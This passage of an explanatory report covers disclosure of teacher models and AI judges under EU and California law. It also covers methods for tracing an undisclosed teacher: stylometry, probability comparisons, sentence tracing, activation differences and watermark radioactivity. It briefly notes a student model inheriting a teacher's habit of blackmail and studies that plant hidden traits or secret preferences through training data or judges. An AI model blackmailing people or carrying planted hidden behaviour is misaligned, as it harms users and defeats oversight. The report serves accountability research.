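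The statements developers have published so far give little detail. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) includes "synthetic distilled data" under the heading for sources and owners, which indicates that a teacher model was used but doesn't identify it. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* attributes its synthetic data to "both internal and third-party models". In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston writes that Anthropic's statement appears to be entirely AI-generated and questions whether the company takes the law seriously.

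xAI, the maker of Grok, is trying to have the law struck down. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. That ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out, and xAI's appeal was still pending in late October. A decision could affect other transparency laws too.

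| | EU public summary | EU documentation form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone | Regulators on request; companies building on the model see some items | Anyone |
| Must the developer name a teacher? | Yes, if the teacher is on the market and the data isn't a public dataset | Data provenance is required, but not in public | No |
| Must it name an AI judge? | Probably, under the same conditions | Not in public | No |

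### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score fell to 41 from 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects stricter scoring, since 55 of the questions were new and the team had tightened others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

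Twelve of the questions are about how a company acquired its data, including its top five sources of synthetic data, its top five sources of new human data and the instructions it gave the people who produced it. On average, companies satisfied 31 per cent of these. Another question covers "model dependencies", such as a teacher used for distillation, and 7 of the 13 companies answered it. None of the 100 questions is specifically about AI judges.

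The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the EU summaries for transparency and for usefulness. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models that seemed to need one. The table combines the two audits for nine companies.

| Company | Data acquisition score, 2025 | Disclosed model dependencies, 2025 | EU summary for a later model (transparency, usefulness) |
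|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | Yes | Granite 4.2: none found |
| Writer | 58% | Yes | Palmyra X6: none found |
| Google | 33% | No | Gemini 3 Pro: C+, C |
| Meta | 33% | Yes | Muse Spark: C, D+ |
| Anthropic | 25% | Yes | Claude Opus 5: C, D+ |
| DeepSeek | 17% | Yes | DeepSeek-V4: D+, D+ |
| OpenAI | 8% | No | GPT-6 Astra: C+, D+ |
| Mistral | 0% | No | Mistral Large 3: C, C |
| xAI | 0% | No | Grok 4.5: C, C |

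The audits use different scales, but their results differ sharply for the companies at the top and bottom of the index. IBM's report for the index satisfied every question about its data, but AIAL couldn't find the summary that EU law requires for IBM's newer models. Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing about how they acquired data, and both now publish summaries, which received middling grades. The law seems to have made some companies disclose information they hadn't volunteered.

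Enforcement may have helped as well. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries it could find around the day enforcement began, and by December AIAL's count had roughly doubled. The earlier count included only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since appeared on the list. The best grades go to small open projects, such as the French company Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus.

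Many summaries are hard to find. There is no central register, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. AIAL also found the language on synthetic data ambiguous, although the template has explicit fields for it. In April or May, an outsider could attribute this to the lack of enforcement, but that explanation no longer applies.

### Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 5

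Claude Opus 5 is a useful comparison with Olmo 3 because its EU summary and an outside assessment of that summary are both public. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* dates from July 2026, and the notes in AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* list details missing from it.

| Question | Olmo 3 Think | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a modified version of another model on the market? | No, and Ai2 publishes its base model | Anthropic's entry is "Not applicable" |
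| How much training data? | 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, with the share from each source | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Which datasets? | All, by name | Only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3 and others | Not listed |
| Who or what judged the responses? | A rule about model size for preference pairs; programs and Qwen3 32B in reinforcement learning | No AI judge listed |
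| Can an outsider read the fine-tuning examples? | Yes | No |
| Can an outsider change the teacher and retrain? | Yes | No |

Everything Goodfire learned about Ai2's preference data depended on the last two rows. Olmo 3's records have gaps, including the unknown share of machine-written web pages and conflicting accounts of Olmo 3 Instruct's teachers. They also cover only the immediate teachers, so an outsider can find out that DeepSeek R1 wrote an answer, but not whose ratings shaped DeepSeek R1.

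The best information about Claude's training comes from documents that no law requires, such as Anthropic's account of how it uses the constitution in training. An outsider can be fairly confident from these documents that earlier Claude models were among the teachers and judges used to train recent ones, but can't tell whether another company's models were too.

Leaving the teachers unnamed breaks the EU's rules if any of them were on the market, even if they were Anthropic's own models. If all of them were unreleased internal models, a general description would have been enough. Only the AI Office can require Anthropic to say which was the case.

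### Why developers stay silent

Trade secrecy is the reason companies give most openly for withholding details of their training data. In its lawsuit over California's training data law, xAI described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued in a later filing that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

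This argument is somewhat convincing for the exact mix of data or the prompts given to a teacher, which a company may have found through expensive experiments, but less so for the teacher's name. The Commission made roughly the same distinction, requiring names but not proportions. IBM also disclosed its sources and stayed in the AI business, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide differences between companies come mainly from choice. Still, a company that had discovered an unusually good teacher would lose something by naming it.

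In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general replies that the law covers only factual commercial information, which consumers need to compare products. A supporting brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that people also need it as citizens. Both arguments seem stronger for disclosing a model's teachers and judges than for disclosing the web pages it was trained on. Few customers would choose a chatbot by the websites in its training data, but some would want to know if a censored model was used to train it.

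Copyright lawsuits have also encouraged secrecy, according to Orr and to Wan and colleagues. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. The risk of such lawsuits explains why companies don't list the books and websites they train on, but it is a poor reason to withhold the name of an AI judge, because the name doesn't show which copyrighted works the student trained on.

Terms of use give developers a more direct reason not to name a teacher model. Several leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so naming one of their models as a teacher could mean admitting a breach of contract. According to the Commission's notice, one benefit of the summaries is that they help companies find out how others have used their models, including through distillation. The developers with the most to report about teacher models therefore have the strongest motive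 to be vague, and an outsider shouldn't treat the absence of a named teacher as evidence that there wasn't one.

### The fields an outsider needs

Orr objects that even a detailed list of contents wouldn't explain why a company chose them or let anyone contest the choice. For values, much of the explanation lies in the instructions given to the writers and judges, and a short form could include these. A developer would fill in four fields for each stage of training:

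- **Starting model:** its name and exact version.
- **Writers:** every model, by version, and every group of people who wrote text that the model learned to imitate, with each one's approximate share of the trained tokens.
- **Judges:** every model or group of people that compared or scored responses, with its approximate share of the judgements. For a reward model, this includes its base model and whoever supplied its ratings.
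- **Instructions:** any principles or prompts that told the writers or judges which positions to favour.

The form would have to cover public datasets as well as private ones. Otherwise, a developer could list WildChat without disclosing that it contains text written by GPT-3.5. Developers could round each teacher's share of the tokens to the nearest 10 per cent, which would keep most of the recipe secret but still let readers tell a main teacher from a minor one. A teacher that wrote less than 5 per cent of the tokens would round to zero, but the developer should still name it, because a few hundred role-play answers were enough to give a Gemini student its teacher's habit of blackmail.

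## Identifying an undisclosed teacher from the finished model

When a developer doesn't name its model's teachers, an outsider can still look for signs of them in the model. The tests they can run depend on their access. Anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, but calculating the probability it assigns to a given text usually requires its weights. Some tests also require an earlier version of the model, or a secret key that only the teacher's developer has.

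### Writing style

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify each student model's teacher from the student's writing. They had five open models from Meta, Mistral and Google write summaries, answers with reasoning, and replies to instructions. They then trained the students, which were copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on one teacher's text each.

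Two obvious methods of identifying a student's teacher failed. Comparing the student's wording with the teachers' was barely better than guessing. Choosing the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable. Google's Gemma, for example, gave low probabilities to summaries written by its own student.

Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so "a very difficult question" became determiner, adverb, adjective, noun. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from the 50 most common four-word patterns. On the students' texts, it chose the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used words and short phrases scored 44 to 68 per cent, though it did slightly better than the grammar classifier on the Alpaca instructions.

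The conditions were easier than in a real investigation. GPT-2 predates modern chatbots, so it had no traits from earlier teachers, and each student had only one teacher. The true teacher was always among the five candidates. If it had been a sixth model, the classifier would still have picked one of the five, because "none of these" wasn't a possible answer. An investigator who uses this method can conclude only that one candidate is a closer match than the others.

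### Comparing the model with an earlier version

A student may assign a high probability to a candidate's text just because the text is easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the student's predictions have improved since an earlier version of the same model. For an answer y that a candidate teacher wrote to a prompt x, they calculate

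score = ℓ(y | x, earlier version) − ℓ(y | x, student)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ℓ falls from 1.10 to 0.80 on teacher A's answers and from 0.65 to 0.60 on teacher B's. The student predicts B's text better, but A scores 0.30 and B only 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher.

The researchers trained 19 student models themselves and gave the method four candidate teachers for each. It identified the correct teacher for all 19, while the student's probabilities alone identified it for two. The method also picked the correct teacher from ten candidates for seven public models known to have trained on DeepSeek R1's text. It doesn't need the original training prompts, and in one test 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

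However, when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method was right for none of the seven. Some companies, including OpenAI with its o1 model, don't show their models' full reasoning, so the method could easily miss those models as teachers.

To allow for a teacher that isn't on the list, Rawat and colleagues name a teacher only if the best candidate beats the second by more than a threshold on two sets of prompts. With the true teacher on the list, this test identified it for 13 of the 19 students. They then removed the true teacher and set the threshold without using any of its students, as an investigator facing an unknown teacher would have to. The test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19. At those rates, if the true teacher is on the list half the time, 5 of every 18 accusations would be wrong. The sample is small, with only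 three teachers, but this error rate is far too high for a public accusation.

The test worked better when the threshold came from other students of the same teacher. It correctly identified R1 as the teacher of six of the seven R1 students, and when R1 was removed from the list of candidates, it didn't name a wrong teacher for any of them.

The researchers also examined Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose teachers are unknown. It had moved most towards DeepSeek R1 since its preview version, and R1 came out between the two releases. If R1 did teach QwQ-32B, then Olmo 3 Think learned from R1 both directly and through the mathematics and code that QwQ-32B generated for it.

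### Tracing single sentences

An investigator who already has a suspected teacher can look for the parts of an answer that most resemble that teacher's writing. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with three models: the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The distilled student writes an answer, and the researchers calculate the probability that each model assigns to every sentence, given the text before it. Each sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

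Each sentence goes into the first class that fits:

1. **Shared:** no two of the three probabilities differ by more than a small threshold α.
2. **Teacher:** the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a second threshold, β.
3. **Student:** the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than β.
4. **Boosted:** the teacher and the original student give similar probabilities, but distillation has changed the student's, usually upwards.

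Suppose a distilled student answers a question about immigration with "Reasonable people disagree." The probabilities here are invented:

| Model | Reasonable | people | disagree | Full stop | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Original student | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Distilled student | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Let α be 0.05 and β be 0.1. The original and distilled students differ by 0.43, so the sentence isn't Shared. The teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by 0.37, so it is a Teacher sentence. If the original student had given it a probability of 0.60, the gap would be only 0.06 and the sentence would be Boosted. At 0.80, it would be a Student sentence.

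Liu and colleagues applied the rule to three public models answering mathematics and science questions. On average, more than 70 per cent of the sentences were Teacher or Boosted. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and makes a plan. Boosted sentences show that distillation can strengthen a habit the student already had.

The method can't find an unknown teacher by itself. It labels a sentence a Teacher sentence whenever the model being tested assigns it a much higher probability than the original student does, whether or not the student ever trained on that model's text. The method also compares specific wordings, and a model can decline to take sides in many ways. To trace a value, an investigator would need to apply the method to many sentences that express the same stance.

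### Style and claimed identity

A model's style and the name it gives itself can point to different teachers. In a 2026 experiment, researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 prompts while imitating one another. They removed explicit mentions of identity from the answers and trained three open models on them. They also trained a classifier to tell the three teachers' writing apart.

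The students picked up some of the imitated style. The classifier's score for the imitated model was 10.6 percentage points higher than for students whose teacher had written normally, although the actual teacher's style was still the strongest in 35 of the 36 students. The names the students gave themselves hardly changed. Claims to be the imitated model rose by 0.3 points, which is compatible with no change, and claims to be the actual teacher stayed 17.7 points higher than in students trained on answers by people.

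On average, the name a student claimed was a better clue to the real writer than the style it borrowed. The claimed name is still weak evidence, because its link to the teacher is erratic. Training the Qwen student on GPT-4o's ordinary answers made it 25 points less likely to call itself GPT. When Gemini imitated Claude by name, the DeepSeek student's claims to be Claude rose 28 points relative to its claims to be Gemini, even though Claude had written none of the answers.

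A model can also learn a name from web pages, which contain many chatbot conversations and articles about ChatGPT. A developer can remove the name without removing the teacher's habits, as happened with the Gemma-taught student in the open replication of Google DeepMind's work.

### Traces of narrow training

An investigator who has the weights of both a model and its earlier version can look for traces of the training data in the difference between their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. They then translate this difference into the words it most resembles, or add it to the model's activations and read what the model writes. For a student trained only on number lists from a cat-loving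 teacher, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and adding the difference turned the student's joke about a barista into one about cats.

The study covered 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing a false fact or giving bad medical advice. A GPT-5 agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

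These traces probably exist because every training example shares one theme, so the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme, even on unrelated text. Adding one web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and the agent generally failed when the amounts were equal. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

Commercial fine-tuning data covers millions of different requests, so this method probably wouldn't reveal a teacher's neutrality on immigration. It might reveal a narrow final stage of training, such as a late set of political answers. In either case, it shows only what the training data was about, not who wrote it.

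### Watermarks that pass to a student

A teacher's developer can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that readers can't see. Language models normally choose among likely next tokens at random. A watermark replaces that randomness with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. In one common scheme, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on, each candidate token v has a probability p and a number R between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest

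R^(1/p)

Suppose the next word in "Immigration is a …" is "complex" with probability 0.6 or "difficult" with probability 0.4, and the key assigns them R values of 0.5 and 0.7. The model writes the word with the higher R^(1/probability), which is "difficult", since 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 and 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31. Over many keys, each word still appears with its original probability. But the chosen words tend to have high R values, and anyone with the key can check this by averaging −ln(1 − R), which comes to about 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

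A student trained on watermarked text learns some of the watermark's word choices. Sander and Fernandez (2024) called this *radioactivity* in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They could detect it with high confidence in a downloadable model when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. The effect may not last, since *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students lost a learned watermark after further fine-tuning on normal text.

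In the *TextSeal* experiments, researchers fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen students on about 2,000 mathematical solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek R1. They tried three watermarks, including Google's SynthID, and detected all three in the students. They fed the watermarked solutions into each student, recorded its most likely token at every step, and scored those tokens with the watermark's key. An outsider would need help from the teacher's developer to run this test, because it requires the key and the watermarked text as well as access to the student's predictions. All the students' fine-tuning text was watermarked, which makes detection easier than when the training text comes from many sources.

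Regulation is also making watermarks more common. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announces that future Claude models will use a version of SynthID to comply with the EU's AI Act. The *TextSeal* results suggest that this watermark could also be used to trace students, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. The mark is weaker in code and factual statements because they leave less choice between words. A student could also have trained on unwatermarked text from older Claude models, so a negative result wouldn't rule out Claude as a teacher.

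An AI judge that only gives scores produces no text to watermark, but its scores can carry a pattern. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a judge scored a student model's answers from 0 to 100. It added 5 points to acceptable answers that followed a secret set of preferences, such as writing "So" instead of "Therefore", and subtracted 5 from those that did the opposite. When the judge used four such preferences at once, students trained on its scores followed them 8 to 15 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. The paper's detection test flagged all eight students it examined that had been trained on the altered scores, and none of 40 models from other families.

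Ordinary further training didn't erase this mark, though training designed to remove it cut the effect in the largest student to 1.8 points. The experiment also suggests how an unmarked judge could shape a student's values. If a consistent 5-point tilt can teach a student to write "So", a judge's slight preference for neutral answers might teach it neutrality. But the test works only if the judge's developer planned it beforehand, so it can't identify the judges of models already trained.

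### From a teacher to a value

Identifying a model's teacher doesn't prove that a particular value came from that teacher. For example, a good detection method should identify DeepSeek as the teacher of Yu and colleagues' financial model. An investigator might then blame DeepSeek for any evasive answer about China, although the model showed no sign of inherited censorship.

The first check is to measure the value in the suspected teacher, the earlier version of the student and the finished model. If the earlier version was neutral on immigration in 60 per cent of answers and the finished model in 65 per cent, the suspected teacher raised neutrality by at most five percentage points, unless other training lowered it. If the teacher usually takes sides, it is unlikely to have caused the increase.

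If the suspected teacher remains plausible, the investigator needs to retrain the earlier version twice, once with the suspect and once with a control teacher, and compare the results. A difference shows that the suspect can pass the value on to this student through the chosen prompts. It doesn't show that this happened in the real training run, because the developer may have used the suspect only for code.

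The risk of identifying the wrong teacher is greatest when models share ancestors or web data. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Rawat and colleagues ranked DeepSeek R1 and the preview version of QwQ highest among the candidate teachers. But R1 also showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1, so it may resemble GPT-OSS because both learned from o1. The comparison was also poor because the only earlier OpenAI model available was GPT-2 XL. The evidence about R1 needs independent confirmation because OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the study and employs one of its authors.

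Another of their tests looks for o1's frequent use of unusual characters. All four students trained on o1's text showed a statistically significant effect, but so did three Gemma 3 models that the researchers chose as controls because they didn't expect Gemma to have learned from o1. The effect was smaller in the Gemma models, but an investigator who looked only at statistical significance would have concluded that Google had trained them on o1's text.

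Even a watermark shows only that marked text reached the student, whose developer may have collected it from public web pages without using the teacher. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should run the same test on models released before the suspected teacher existed. Those models can't have learned from it, so if they also test positive, the test is detecting something other than that teacher. In the EU, the AI Office can ask the developer for the training records, which are better evidence than any of these tests.
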